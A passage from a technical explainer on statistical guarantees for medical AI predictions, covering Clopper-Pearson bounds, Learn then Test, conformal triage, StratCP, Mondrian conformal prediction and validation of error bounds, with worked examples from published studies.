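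However, the reported bounds are lower than those the formula gives. For the 1% target, the published figures imply about 31 errors among 3,911 accepted calibration photographs. The Clopper-Pearson bound for that count at 99.9% confidence is about 1.3%, or 1.5% with the correction for the search, but the paper reports 0.99%. The method can still provide a guarantee, but these thresholds do not seem to have the claimed 99.9% confidence.

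### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. Before looking at the calibration labels, fix a list of *N* thresholds.
2. For each threshold, compute a p-value for the hypothesis that its error rate is above the target α. For right-or-wrong labels, this can be *F*(*k*; *m*, α), the probability of *k* or fewer errors in *m* accepted cases if the true rate is α.
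3. Keep the thresholds that pass after a correction for testing *N* of them. With the Bonferroni correction, these are the ones with a p-value of at most δ/*N*.
4. Use the most permissive threshold that passed. If none passed, certify nothing.

For labels, passing the test in step 3 is the same as having a Clopper-Pearson bound, computed at δ/*N*, no higher than α. With other p-values, the method also applies to the size of errors.

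With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold that passes has a true error rate of at most α. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even by a criterion computed from the same calibration cases, such as the number of missed cancers.

The Bonferroni correction makes each test harder to pass as the list of thresholds grows. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this. The developer chooses an order in advance, usually from strict to permissive, tests each threshold at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold that exceeds the error target only if the first such threshold in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

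Suppose the X-ray developer fixes 20 thresholds, each accepting about 50 more X-rays than the one before. With the Bonferroni correction and a 3% target, the most permissive passing threshold accepts 650 X-rays, with 7 errors and a bound of 2.8%. Fixed-sequence testing that starts at 300 accepted X-rays can reach 700 (10 errors, bound 2.4%) before it fails at 750 (15 errors, bound 3.1%). But a sequence that started at 50 would stop at once and certify nothing, because the bound for 50 accepted X-rays is 5.8% even with no errors.

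Splitting the calibration set also avoids the correction if the developer tests only one threshold on the second part. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses this approach for answers to mathematics problems. The chosen threshold passed in 12 of 20 random splits of the data, and the method certified nothing in the other eight.

A bound on errors does not limit the number of referrals. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single guarantee that covers the error rate among accepted cases, the share of cases accepted, and the net benefit after the cost of referrals.

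### Conformal triage of head CT scans

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024) applied Learn then Test to head CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital and called their method conformal triage. Their model was built to detect bleeding inside the skull, but on ordinary hospital scans it also detected other major abnormalities, such as brain tumours. It gives a probability for each slice of a scan, and a second step combines these probabilities into one number for the whole scan.

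Two thresholds on that number divide the scans into those above the upper threshold, which are high-risk, those below the lower one, which are low-risk, and the rest, which are uncertain. The researchers choose the upper threshold to meet a target for PPV in the high-risk group and the lower one to meet a target for NPV in the low-risk group. Each choice uses a binomial upper limit on the group's error rate. If both targets must hold with probability 1 − δ, each threshold is allowed a δ/2 probability of missing its target.

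The main dataset had 9,122 consecutive scans. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports by matching text patterns, and a senior neuroradiologist then verified them. The researchers calibrated on 3,000 of these scans and tested on the rest. They also tested on a second set of 827 consecutive scans, which a neuroradiologist with more than 30 years of experience had examined closely.

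With targets of 90% for PPV and 95% for NPV, conformal triage left 14% of the scans in the main test set undecided. A single threshold with an NPV of 95% would have had a PPV of only 55%, with 233 false positives. Conformal triage had 8 false positives, about 5% of its high-risk group.

Those percentages imply that the single threshold made about 520 positive calls, about 285 of them correct. The high-risk group had only about 160 scans, about 150 of them abnormal. The other 135 or so abnormal scans were presumably in the uncertain group, so the system is safe only if someone reads that group promptly.

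The comparison with rules set by hand was closer. A neuroradiologist designed a rule that called a scan positive if at least three slices had a probability of 0.9 or more, and negative if at most one slice was above 0.6. On the main dataset, this rule had a PPV of 70% and an NPV of 96%, and also left 14% of scans undecided. On the carefully labelled set, its PPV was 92%. Conformal triage has the advantage of letting a hospital set the targets itself and recalibrate when its patients change.

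On the carefully labelled set, conformal triage met the PPV target but missed the NPV target. The researchers blame the calibration labels. A radiologist's report may not mention an abnormality, and the scan then counts as normal. Suppose the low-risk group contains 1,000 scans, 60 of them abnormal, but the reports mention only 40 of the abnormalities. Against the reports the NPV is 96%, which is above the target. Against a careful reading it is 94%, which is below. Missing labels have the opposite effect on PPV, because some correct positive calls count as false alarms. The PPV therefore looks worse in calibration than it is, and a threshold that meets the target on those labels has some margin. (This may also explain part of the gap between 70% and 92% for the hand-made rule.)

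The guarantee limits how often the system disagrees with labels like those in the calibration set. If those labels systematically miss disease, the low-risk group can also contain missed disease, and adding more calibration scans would not fix this.

### Target, bound and observed error

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to classify everyday photographs, then compared five uncertainty scores. The network classified 92.9% of its 10,000 test images correctly. Gogulapati fixed 21 candidate thresholds for each score in advance and tried calibration sets of 250, 500 and 1,000 images. This made 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration set size, so the Bonferroni correction divided the 5% failure probability by 315.

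The results for entropy, with a target error rate of 5%, were:

| Calibration images | Accepted in calibration | Errors among them | Bound | Test images accepted | Observed test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 178 | 0 | 4.80% | 70.8% | 0.65% |
| 500 | 401 | 4 | 4.22% | 80.6% | 1.30% |
| 1,000 | 846 | 15 | 4.03% | 84.8% | 2.05% |

The user sets the target error. The bound is calculated from the calibration images and determines whether a threshold passes. The observed test error is measured on one further sample. It was well below 5% in every row because the bound allows for the chance of an unrepresentative calibration sample and for 315 tests. A larger calibration set reduces that allowance, so the method can accept more images, including some less certain ones, and the observed error rises towards the target.

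With 250 calibration images, no threshold could be certified at the 5% error target for distance from the training data or for the score combining distance, entropy and the highest class probability. The other three scores each had a threshold that passed. After the correction, a threshold needs at least 171 accepted images to pass, even if none is an error. One candidate threshold for entropy accepted 178 images without an error, while the distance and combined scores ranked some errors too early to pass. With 1,000 calibration images, the distance score accepted 62.0% of the test set and the combined score accepted 80.6%.

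Part of this difficulty came from comparing so many combinations. A hospital with one score, one calibration set and 21 thresholds would need 118 error-free cases, or 59 with fixed-sequence testing. To be certain of meeting the target, it would still have to accept fewer predictions than the target allows. At a target of 10%, for example, the network could have accepted every test image, since it was wrong on only 7.1% of them, but even with 1,000 calibration images, no score yielded a certified threshold that accepted more than 94%.

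The same limits appear with medical images. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, tested rules that turn a model's output into an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. Their error rate is the share of severe cases that receive a harmful action, for example a melanoma sent to routine follow-up. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, their method reduced this rate from 4.68% to 0.54% on average. But a rule that made such errors in 0.50% of severe test cases had an upper bound of 4.69% on its error rate, because only 366 severe cases were available and the bound was corrected for testing many candidate rules.

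The rules for chest X-rays and skin images could therefore meet a target of 5%, but no rule in any of the three datasets could meet 1%. For squamous cell carcinoma, a rare skin cancer, the corrected bound was 21.6% even though there were no harmful actions in 42 cases. At that level of correction, certifying a 5% target takes about 200 error-free cases, and a 1% target about 1,000.

The number of cases needed also rises steeply as the target approaches the true error rate. In a rare-disease setting, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) gives the requirement as about 20 accepted cases for a target of 40%, 50 for 30% and 2,660 for 20%, with a failure probability of 10%. The true error rate was therefore probably only slightly below 20%. Since the system accepted only 10% of cases, obtaining 2,660 accepted cases would require about 26,600 patients.

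These figures assume independent cases, but the model tended to get all patients with the same disease right or all of them wrong. The available cases therefore provided only as much information as 268 to 322 independent ones. Any hospital will also eventually see a rare disease that was not in its calibration set. When the researchers tested on diseases missing from the calibration set, the error rate exceeded its limit in 11% to 44% of splits, even with a method designed for cases clustered by disease.

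### Selecting patients with StratCP

All these methods choose a threshold first and then apply it to new patients. StratCP, from *Act or Defer* (2026) by Harvard's Zitnik Lab, instead evaluates a group of new patients together and selects those whose predictions clinicians could act on. The lab designed it for foundation models, large models pretrained on broad collections of data. For the remaining patients, StratCP returns a prediction set, a list of labels meant to include the true one.

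The selection step controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of wrong calls among the selected patients:

FDR = E[wrong calls among selected patients / selected patients],

where the ratio counts as zero if the method selects nobody. Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès developed this step in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022). They showed why ordinary prediction sets are not enough, using data in which only 3% of candidate drugs were active. The sets contained the truth for 90% of the drugs, as promised. But among the drugs whose set contained only the label "active", about 80% were inactive. A 90% promise allows 100 mistakes per 1,000 drugs, and if the sets single out only 50 drugs as active, 40 of those can be wrong without breaking it.

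For a call such as "this tumour has an IDH mutation", StratCP computes a p-value for each new patient. In simplified form it is

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of calibration patients and *b* is how many of them lack the mutation but have a confidence at least as high as the new patient's. With 999 calibration patients and *b* = 9, *p* is 1%. The method then sorts the *N* new patients by p-value and finds the largest *r* for which the *r*-th smallest is at most *qr*/*N*, where *q* is the target FDR. It selects those *r* patients.

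Suppose the 20th smallest p-value among 100 new patients is 1%. About 1% of all patients lack the mutation but have confidence that high, so the 100 should include about one such patient. If the method selects 20 patients, about one of those 20 calls would be wrong, or 5%.

The unselected patients are harder cases than average, so prediction sets calibrated on everyone would contain the true label too rarely. StratCP therefore calibrates these sets only on patients the same rule would have left unselected. An optional step groups clinically related labels, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease, without changing how often the sets contain the true label.

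The lab tested StratCP on retinal images and brain tumour tissue slides, with an error target of 5%. It compared StratCP with standard conformal prediction, which acts when a prediction set contains only one label.

| Task | StratCP | Standard conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Eye disease, 39 classes | 119.2 patients selected, 4.8% wrong | 97.5 selected, 4.0% wrong |
| IDH-mutant tumours | 4.6% wrong | 9.6% wrong |
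| Glioma patients surviving at least 18 months | 36.6 selected, 4.6% wrong | 2.1 selected |

In the survival task, accepting the model's most probable answer would have led to errors for 22.3% of the selected patients. A second paper, also titled *Act or Defer*, applies StratCP to models of electronic health records, for tasks such as predicting pancreatic cancer. StratCP again controlled the FDR for each class and helped most with rarer classes.

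For some gliomas, a diagnosis from the ordinary stained slide could replace molecular tests. In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik project that this would save about 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 per case of IDH-wildtype glioblastoma, a common type. They list prospective trials as future work.

### An average of 5% and a bound that holds with 95% probability

An FDR of 5% is an average over many possible calibration sets and groups of new patients. If nine calibration sets in ten led to 3% wrong calls and the tenth led to 23%, the average would still be 5%. Learn then Test with α and δ both at 5% would not allow this, because at most one calibration set in twenty may lead to a true error rate above 5%. However, it does not limit how high the error rate can be for that one set.

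Li and Yu report both estimates and bounds, which differ widely for their 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma. A simple estimate that is not too low on average, (errors + 1)/(cases + 1), gives 2.3%. A single 95% Clopper-Pearson bound is 6.9%, and their corrected bound is 21.6%. They treat the simple estimate as a description and use only the corrected bound to certify a claim.

Controlling the average error rate requires less margin, which is why StratCP's error rates came close to 5% while ShiftGuard's stayed near 2% or lower. A hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year has more reason to want the high-probability bound, because its single calibration could give an error rate above the average.

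The size of the group also affects what the target guarantees. If a hospital runs StratCP on one patient at a time with a 5% target, the rule selects the patient when *p* is at most 5%. The chance that a patient is both selected and wrongly labelled is then at most 5%. If the rule selects only one patient in ten, up to half of the selected patients could have wrong labels even though the FDR is still 5%, because each patient who is not selected counts as zero errors and lowers the average.

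### Controlling errors among the sick and the healthy

PPV, NPV and the FDR all describe errors among patients who received the same label. All three can look good even when the model misses most patients who have the disease. Suppose a model gives a definite label to 1,000 X-rays, of which 20 show pneumonia. It labels 12 of those 20 negative and labels the other 988 correctly. The NPV is 98.8% and the PPV is 100%, but the model has missed 60% of the pneumonia cases.

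Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, control the two error rates within the true classes instead. For class *i*, the selective error is

*R*ᵢ = P(wrong label | true class is *i* and the system gives a label).

The user sets an error limit for each class, and two thresholds on the score leave an undecided zone between them. The thresholds are chosen to make that zone as small as possible while both limits hold together with probability 1 − δ. Without the zone, even a perfect model may be unable to meet both limits, because the scores of sick and healthy patients overlap.

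The developer tests every pair of thresholds on the calibration set. Each pair gets one statistic per class, which rises with every correct label and falls with every error. The pair passes if both statistics exceed a critical value. Rava and Gang prove that, within one class, a single sequence of random coin tosses can represent all the bad pairs. If any bad pair passes, the statistic for that sequence must exceed the critical value at some point. They calculate the probability of this exactly, so the method needs no Bonferroni correction for the number of pairs. The final rule combines the decisions of all the pairs that passed.

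The guarantee still holds if the disease becomes more or less common, provided that sick patients still resemble the sick patients in the calibration set and healthy patients still resemble the healthy ones. PPV and NPV, however, change with prevalence. Wrong calibration labels, as in the head CT study, would still undermine the guarantee.

Rava and Gang tested the method on records of criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. The table shows the average share of people left undecided, with 4,000 calibration cases and the same limit for both error rates:

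| Limit on each error rate | Rava and Gang | Learn then Test, fixed sequence | Learn then Test, corrected for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95.8% | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 74.2% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 42.8% | 40.9% |

When up to 25% of the labels in each class were allowed to be wrong, fixed-sequence testing left everyone undecided in 342 of 1,000 random splits of the data, because it stopped at an early failure. The new method left everyone undecided in only one split. But the score was poor, which no calibration method can make up for, and nearly two thirds of the people remained undecided even at this limit.

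### Language models that extract clinical data

Thresholds can also apply to individual facts within a document. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used language models to extract items such as drug information and radiological findings from text. They calibrated a confidence threshold to limit the share of accepted items that were wrong.

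The models were underconfident on drug labels, which have a fixed structure, and overconfident on radiology reports, which are free text. A threshold calibrated on drug labels could therefore let too many errors through in radiology reports, so each document type needs its own calibration set. Thresholds set for individual categories of items also behaved differently from a single threshold for all categories.

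In the published version, GPT-4.1 extracted 110,664 items from 1,000 drug labels and got 97.7% right. A hospital with a 5% error target could accept them all, including about 2,500 wrong ones, and would need a threshold only if its target were below 2.3%. The large number of items can make the result look more precise than it is, because each label supplied about 110 items on average and errors within one label may be related, like those on several scans from one patient.

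## Bounding the size of errors within each bin

The guarantees so far limit how often accepted outputs are wrong. For a landmark or an outline, a hospital may also want to limit the size of the errors. It might require, for example, that at least 90% of the landmarks in a bin lie within 6 mm of the true point. Quantile Binning cannot guarantee this because its bounds follow the average error at each score. Conformal prediction can, because its limit comes from the upper end of the calibration errors.

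### Split conformal prediction

In the split version, the developer trains the model on one set of cases and calibrates it on another. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure for *n* calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, such as 90%:

1. Run the model on the calibration cases and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
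3. Compute *k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉. The *k*-th smallest error is the bound, *q*.
4. For a new case, report the interval from *q* below the prediction to *q* above it.

For a landmark, the interval becomes a circle of radius *q* around the predicted point. For an outline, the error can be one minus the Dice score, so *q* limits how far the outline falls short of full overlap.

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, then

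P(new error ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α.

The new error is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is among the *k* smallest is therefore *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This argument does not depend on the quality of the model, although a poor model gets a larger *q*.

### Low coverage among uncertain cases

This guarantee applies to all cases taken together. The intervals' coverage (the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value) can be 90% overall but much lower among uncertain cases. The same is true of the prediction sets that conformal prediction returns for labels.

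In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification*, Octadion, Yudistira and Muflikhah (2026) trained a network to recognise 11 organs in abdominal CT images. A standard conformal method with a target of 90% produced sets that contained the right organ in 93.2% of 17,778 test images. Ten of the sets listed more than one organ, and only six of those contained the right one.

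Ten images are too few to measure coverage, since the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for six out of ten is 26% to 88%. The bigger problem is that the method flagged so few images. The network's most probable label was right 93.2% of the time, already above the target, so the method could return that label alone for nearly every image. About 1,200 images got a single wrong label without being flagged as uncertain.

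The standard method penalises long sets. Octadion and colleagues instead grouped images by set size and chose the penalty that kept coverage in the worst group closest to 90%. The new method listed several organs for 1,244 images, and coverage was at least 94% in every group. They call the method a heuristic, so it does not guarantee coverage for each group. The images were only 28 by 28 pixels, which may have caused some of the uncertainty.

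A single conformal bound can be too wide for most samples and too narrow for those with the largest errors. *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction* (Boruah, 2026) gives an example from materials science, in which one dataset contained the fatigue strength of 437 samples. Boruah sorted the samples into four bins by predicted strength and used the same bound for all of them. Coverage was 91.2% overall and at least 96.9% in three bins, but only 73.5% in the bin with the highest predictions, where the errors were largest.

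### A separate bound for each bin

Mondrian conformal prediction repeats the calculation within each bin, using only that bin's calibration errors. If bin *b* has *n*ᵦ calibration cases, its bound *q*ᵦ is the ⌈(1 − α)(*n*ᵦ + 1)⌉-th smallest of their errors, and

P(new error ≤ *q*ᵦ | new case falls in bin *b*) ≥ 1 − α for every bin.

In Boruah's example, this brought coverage to between 91.5% and 92.6% in all four bins.

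Suppose 19 calibration landmarks fall in the lowest-uncertainty bin, with these errors in millimetres:

0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.5, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 4.9, 6.4, 11.8

For a 90% bound, *k* = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest error, 6.4 mm. The same calculation gives a bound of 11.8 mm for 95% (*k* = 19) and 4.2 mm for 80% (*k* = 16). The average error is 3.0 mm, and six of the 19 errors exceed it. A hospital that tolerates errors of up to 5 mm could accept this bin if it wanted the limit to hold for 80% of landmarks, but not for 90%. The 90% bound does not limit how large the other 10% of errors can be.

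The developer has to fix the bins without using the calibration cases, unless the bins are equal-count and the developer leaves out the cases at the bin boundaries. This exception holds because Gupta and Ramdas's argument for error rates also applies to error sizes.

The guarantee applies to a whole bin, not to each part of it. When Boruah split each of the four bins in two, the coverage of the Mondrian intervals became more uneven than chance would explain on three of five datasets. More bins would help, but no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual patient. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method that guarantees 90% coverage at every exact value of a continuous input, whatever the distribution of the data, must return an infinitely wide interval at least 90% of the time.

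### The number of cases in a bin

The calculation fails if *k* is larger than the number of calibration cases in the bin, because there is no *k*-th smallest error to use. The bound is then infinite. A finite bound requires

*n*ᵦ ≥ (1 − α)/α,

which is 9 cases for a 90% bound and 19 for a 95% bound. The heart experiments with Quantile Binning had about 30 calibration images in five bins, or six per bin. For a 90% bound, *k* would be ⌈0.9 × 7⌉ = 7, so none of the five bins would have a finite bound. The largest of six errors is a valid bound only for targets up to 6/7, or about 86%.

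With so few cases, a developer could instead scale one bound by the uncertainty score. They divide each calibration error by the case's score, find the conformal bound *q* for these ratios, and give a new case with score *u* the bound *q* × *u*. If *q* is 2.5, a landmark with a score of 2 mm gets a bound of 5 mm, and one with a score of 6 mm gets 15 mm. All 30 images contribute to *q*, but the guarantee again applies only to all cases together, not to each bin. On the fatigue data, a method of this kind had 85.8% coverage in the worst bin, which was higher than with a single bound but lower than with separate bounds for each bin.

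### An average over calibration sets

The 90% in a conformal guarantee, like StratCP's FDR, is an average over both calibration sets and new cases. If the cases are independent and the errors have a continuous distribution, the true coverage after a single calibration follows a beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*.

For a 90% bound from 9 cases, *k* is 9, and the chance that the true coverage is below *t* is *t*⁹. Coverage averages the intended 90% across calibration sets, but it falls below 80% for about 13% of them and below 72% for about 5%. With 99 cases, coverage falls below about 85% for 5% of calibration sets.

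A developer can correct for this by choosing a larger *k*, so that coverage reaches the target with a stated probability. For the largest error in a bin, the requirement is (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, where *n* is the number of cases in the bin and δ the allowed chance of failure. This is the same condition as for a bin without errors under the Clopper-Pearson bound, so the sample sizes are also the same. The table shows the smallest number of cases a bin needs:

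| Target coverage | On average | With 95% probability | With 95% probability in five bins at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 |

At these minimum sizes, the bound is always the largest calibration error in the bin, so one badly misplaced landmark would set the bound for all future patients in that bin. The stronger guarantee also requires the cases to be independent, while the average guarantee only requires them to be exchangeable.

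### The small-sample critique

Researchers often describe conformal guarantees as valid for calibration sets of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that this gives a false sense of safety in medicine, where labelled data are often scarce. The guarantees hold on average over possible calibration sets. That average would be the relevant figure if a hospital recalibrated with new cases before each round of predictions, which Kladny and colleagues consider infeasible.

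To demonstrate the problem, they trained a model to recognise nine tissue types in images of colon slides. They then calibrated it repeatedly with sets of 10, 50 or 200 images and a coverage target of 90%. With 10 images, 19% of the calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 images, none did.

The beta distribution predicts nearly the same result: coverage falls below 85% for about 20% of calibration sets with 10 images, 11% with 50 and less than 2% with 200. A developer can work out this risk before collecting any data. Kladny and colleagues consider the stronger guarantee meaningful only with very large calibration sets, though they exempt Learn then Test and similar methods, which already provide bounds that hold with a stated probability. Their view seems too pessimistic for a single bin, since 29 cases can be enough at a 90% target, although the bound may be too wide to be useful.

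*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds the same wide spread in coverage on synthetic data and proposes changing the quantile to correct for it. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that methods for correcting uneven coverage need extra calibration data, which might be more useful for training. It also advises against using conformal prediction to choose which labels to accept, because other methods do this better.

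### Regions for landmarks in two and three dimensions

A circle around a landmark covers more area than necessary if the uncertainty runs along a curve of bone. In *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction*, Jonkers and colleagues let the region take any shape. Their network divides the image into a grid and gives each cell a probability of containing the landmark. Interpolation between the cells gives every point a value. The method then picks a cut-off that the value at the true landmark reached in enough calibration images, where the same corrected count as before determines how many are enough. The region for a new image contains every point whose value is at least the cut-off, so it can be long and thin or split into separate pieces.

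They tested the method on skull X-rays with 19 landmarks, X-rays of dogs' hips with 12, and three-dimensional CT scans with 14 landmarks on the lower jaw and its teeth. Each dataset had about 100 calibration images. The table gives results for 95% regions on the skull X-rays and the CT scans:

| Method | Coverage, X-rays | Mean area | Coverage, CT | Mean volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5.5% | 0.3 mm² | 29.5% | 233 mm³ |
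| Ensemble | 25.2% | 5.1 mm² | 13.4% | 63 mm³ |
| Spread of the heatmap | 78.6% | 5.9 mm² | 81.9% | 627 mm³ |
| Conformal ellipses or ellipsoids | 94.6% | 15.8 mm² | 95.0% | 2,972 mm³ |
| Conformal regions of any shape | 94.6% | 12.1 mm² | 93.2% | 66 mm³ |

The first three methods assume that errors follow a normal distribution and have no conformal correction. Their regions missed the true point far more often than the intended 5%. Dropout and ensembles also fail to detect errors that all their predictions share. The conformal regions contained the true point close to 95% of the time, and the flexible ones were also small. A circle with an area of 12.1 mm² has a radius of about 2 mm. The 93.2% coverage on CT scans is slightly below the target, which can easily happen with a single calibration set of 100.

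A simpler approach was to treat the heatmap as a true probability distribution and add the most probable pixels until their total probability reached 95%. After temperature scaling, this gave 95.3% coverage on the skull X-rays. Coverage was only 87.5% when Jonkers and colleagues applied it to an ensemble's average heatmap for the CT scans. The approach doesn't guarantee 95% coverage on a new dataset.

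The size of a region could also serve as an uncertainty score, but probably not a very good one. For the flexible regions, the rank correlation between size and actual error was 0.34 on the skull X-rays and 0.28 on the CT scans. Jonkers and colleagues did not calibrate by bin and note that doing so leaves fewer cases for each calculation. If 100 images were split evenly into five bins, the 95% error bound for each bin would be the largest of its 20 errors.

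### Warnings for parts of an outline

A limit on the Dice score does not show a reviewer which part of an outline is wrong. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) describes a system that uses a second network to estimate each pixel's chance of being wrong. The system leaves the outline unchanged and highlights the pixels whose estimate is above a threshold. The aim is to limit the share of wrong pixels that are not highlighted.

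They set the threshold by conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of exceeding a bound. Let *L*ⱼ be the share of wrong pixels without a warning in calibration image *j*. The method chooses the strictest threshold for which

(*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ δ.

The expected share of a new image's errors that go without a warning is then at most δ. The added 1 accounts for the worst case, in which none of the new image's errors get a warning. With δ = 20% and 49 calibration images, the average share over those images has to be 18.4% or lower.

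Most wrong pixels lie close to the edge of the outline, where software and experts disagree slightly. A single threshold can meet the target by covering these errors and still overlook a missed part of a tumour further away. Paul and colleagues therefore calibrated one threshold for pixels within 5 pixels of the predicted edge and another for the rest. This is the Mondrian idea applied to regions of an image instead of bins of patients. They used photographs of skin lesions and ultrasound images of the breast, with a target of 20%:

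| | Skin, one threshold | Skin, two thresholds | Breast, one threshold | Breast, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors without a warning, near the edge | 13.7% | 18.8% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Errors without a warning, elsewhere | 31.8% | 19.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Share of the image highlighted | 9.8% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |

With two thresholds, the warnings also reached more of the larger areas that the outlines had missed: 82% instead of 72% on skin images, and 76% instead of 61% on breast images. However, this left more area to check, and the increase was uneven across images. In one breast image out of ten, the system highlighted more than about a third of the picture. The 20.9% figure is slightly above the target, which can happen because the guarantee holds only on average. The breast dataset has no patient identifiers, so the researchers had to assume that its images were independent.

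A stronger guarantee required highlighting more area. To keep the chance that an image exceeds the 20% limit at or below 5% in each region, the system had to highlight 23.7% of the average skin image and 38.6% of the average breast image. A weak score also increases the highlighted area, but the guarantee remains valid. With a much simpler network in place of the second one, the system still met both targets on skin images but highlighted 17.8% of the picture.

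The thresholds did not carry over to another collection of skin images, where 26.2% of errors away from the edge had no warning. After recalibration with 100 images from that collection, this share fell to an average of 19.3% over repeated random splits, but it still exceeded 20% in 41% of the splits. Recalibration could not help with confident errors, such as a small lesion that the software missed and to which the second network responded only weakly.

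### Limiting the total or average error

A hospital may care more about the combined error of all the predictions it accepts than about a limit for each bin. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, propose a method called SCoRE that decides which predictions to accept and limits either their total or their average error. The error *L* can be any quantity scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as a squared difference or the distance between an AI-written radiology report and an expert's. Let ψ be 1 if the system accepts a prediction and 0 if it refers the case. The two quantities are

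marginal deployment risk = E[*L*ψ],

selective deployment risk = E[Σ *L*ⱼψⱼ / max(1, Σ ψⱼ)], summed over all new patients *j*.

If the first quantity is at most α, the expected total error for *m* patients is at most α*m*. The second quantity is the expected average error per accepted prediction.

Suppose 100 patients need a landmark measurement, an error of 20 mm or more counts as 1, smaller errors count in proportion, and α is 5%. Limiting the marginal risk keeps the expected total error of accepted predictions at or below 100 mm. Their errors can then average 2 mm if the system accepts 50 predictions, or 10 mm if it accepts only 10. Limiting the selective risk keeps the expected average error of accepted predictions at or below 1 mm, however many the system accepts. Bai and Jin recommend limiting the marginal risk for a fixed error budget and the selective risk when every accepted group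 should be low-risk.

SCoRE uses the calibration cases to compute an e-value for each new patient, a number *e* ≥ 0 for which E[*Le*] ≤ 1. To limit the total, it can accept the prediction when *e* ≥ 1/α. Every accepted patient then has α*e* ≥ 1, so *L* ≤ α*Le*. Since E[α*Le*] ≤ α, the marginal risk is at most α. To limit the average, SCoRE compares the e-values of all the new patients together. When *L* records only whether a prediction is right or wrong, this reduces to the selection method of Jin and Candès that StratCP uses.

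Bai and Jin tested the total-error version on partly simulated health data, with 50 patients awaiting predictions each day. The total squared error stayed within its limit. In both versions, the limit holds only on average over calibration sets. A hospital that worries mainly about large errors can set *L* to 1 above a tolerance and 0 below it. The selective risk is then the expected share of accepted predictions with errors above the tolerance.

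## Testing the bounds before and after deployment

A developer computes a bound from one set of patients, and a hospital applies it to others. Further labelled cases can reveal a mistake in the calculation or a difference between the two groups of patients. A sound test has five steps:

1. Freeze the model, the score, the thresholds and the bounds, and write down what counts as an error.
2. Make sure that no patient appears in more than one of the training, calibration and test sets.
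3. Run the system on the test set and check the share of cases in each bin.
4. Compare the errors in each bin with its bound.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at a hospital that supplied no training or calibration cases, and again on patients who arrive later.

The freeze has to include the network's weights, because retraining can change how the score ranks cases even if accuracy stays the same. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, two training runs of one network on brain tumour scans both reached 96.49% accuracy, but the area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.0027 for one and 0.0204 for the other. Each run would therefore have needed its own thresholds and bounds.

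The same study shows why the sets must be kept apart. An early version split the images at random and reached 98.9% accuracy. Nearly half of the 7,200 images had a near-copy elsewhere in the collection, so many test images were almost identical to training images. With near-copies kept on the same side of the split, accuracy was about 96%. The error rate was thus more than three times as high, although the early version may have differed in other ways too. The files did not identify patients, so different images of one patient could still have been on both sides.

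Checking the bin shares requires no labels. With five equal-count bins and 1,000 cases each in the calibration and test sets, each bin should receive about 16.5% to 23.5% of the test cases. A share well outside this range suggests that the scores have shifted, so the bounds may no longer apply.

For the last step, the hospital can run the system without showing its output to clinicians, so that the AI does not influence their diagnoses. If a bound fails at an outside hospital, that hospital needs to calibrate the system on its own patients.

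### Why one test set rarely settles the question

Suppose a bin had 2 errors in 200 calibration cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.1% on the error rate, and 200 test cases then fall in the same bin. If the true error rate is exactly 3.1%, the bound is correct, but about 43% of the time the test set will still contain 7 or more errors, which puts the observed rate above the bound. If the true rate is 5%, the bound is wrong, but the observed rate will still be below the bound about 12% of the time.

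The developer therefore has to allow for chance in the test set as well:

| Errors in 200 test cases | Conclusion about the 3.1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | The test set supports it independently, with an upper limit of 3.1% or less |
| 3 to 10 | The test set is compatible with true rates on both sides of the bound |
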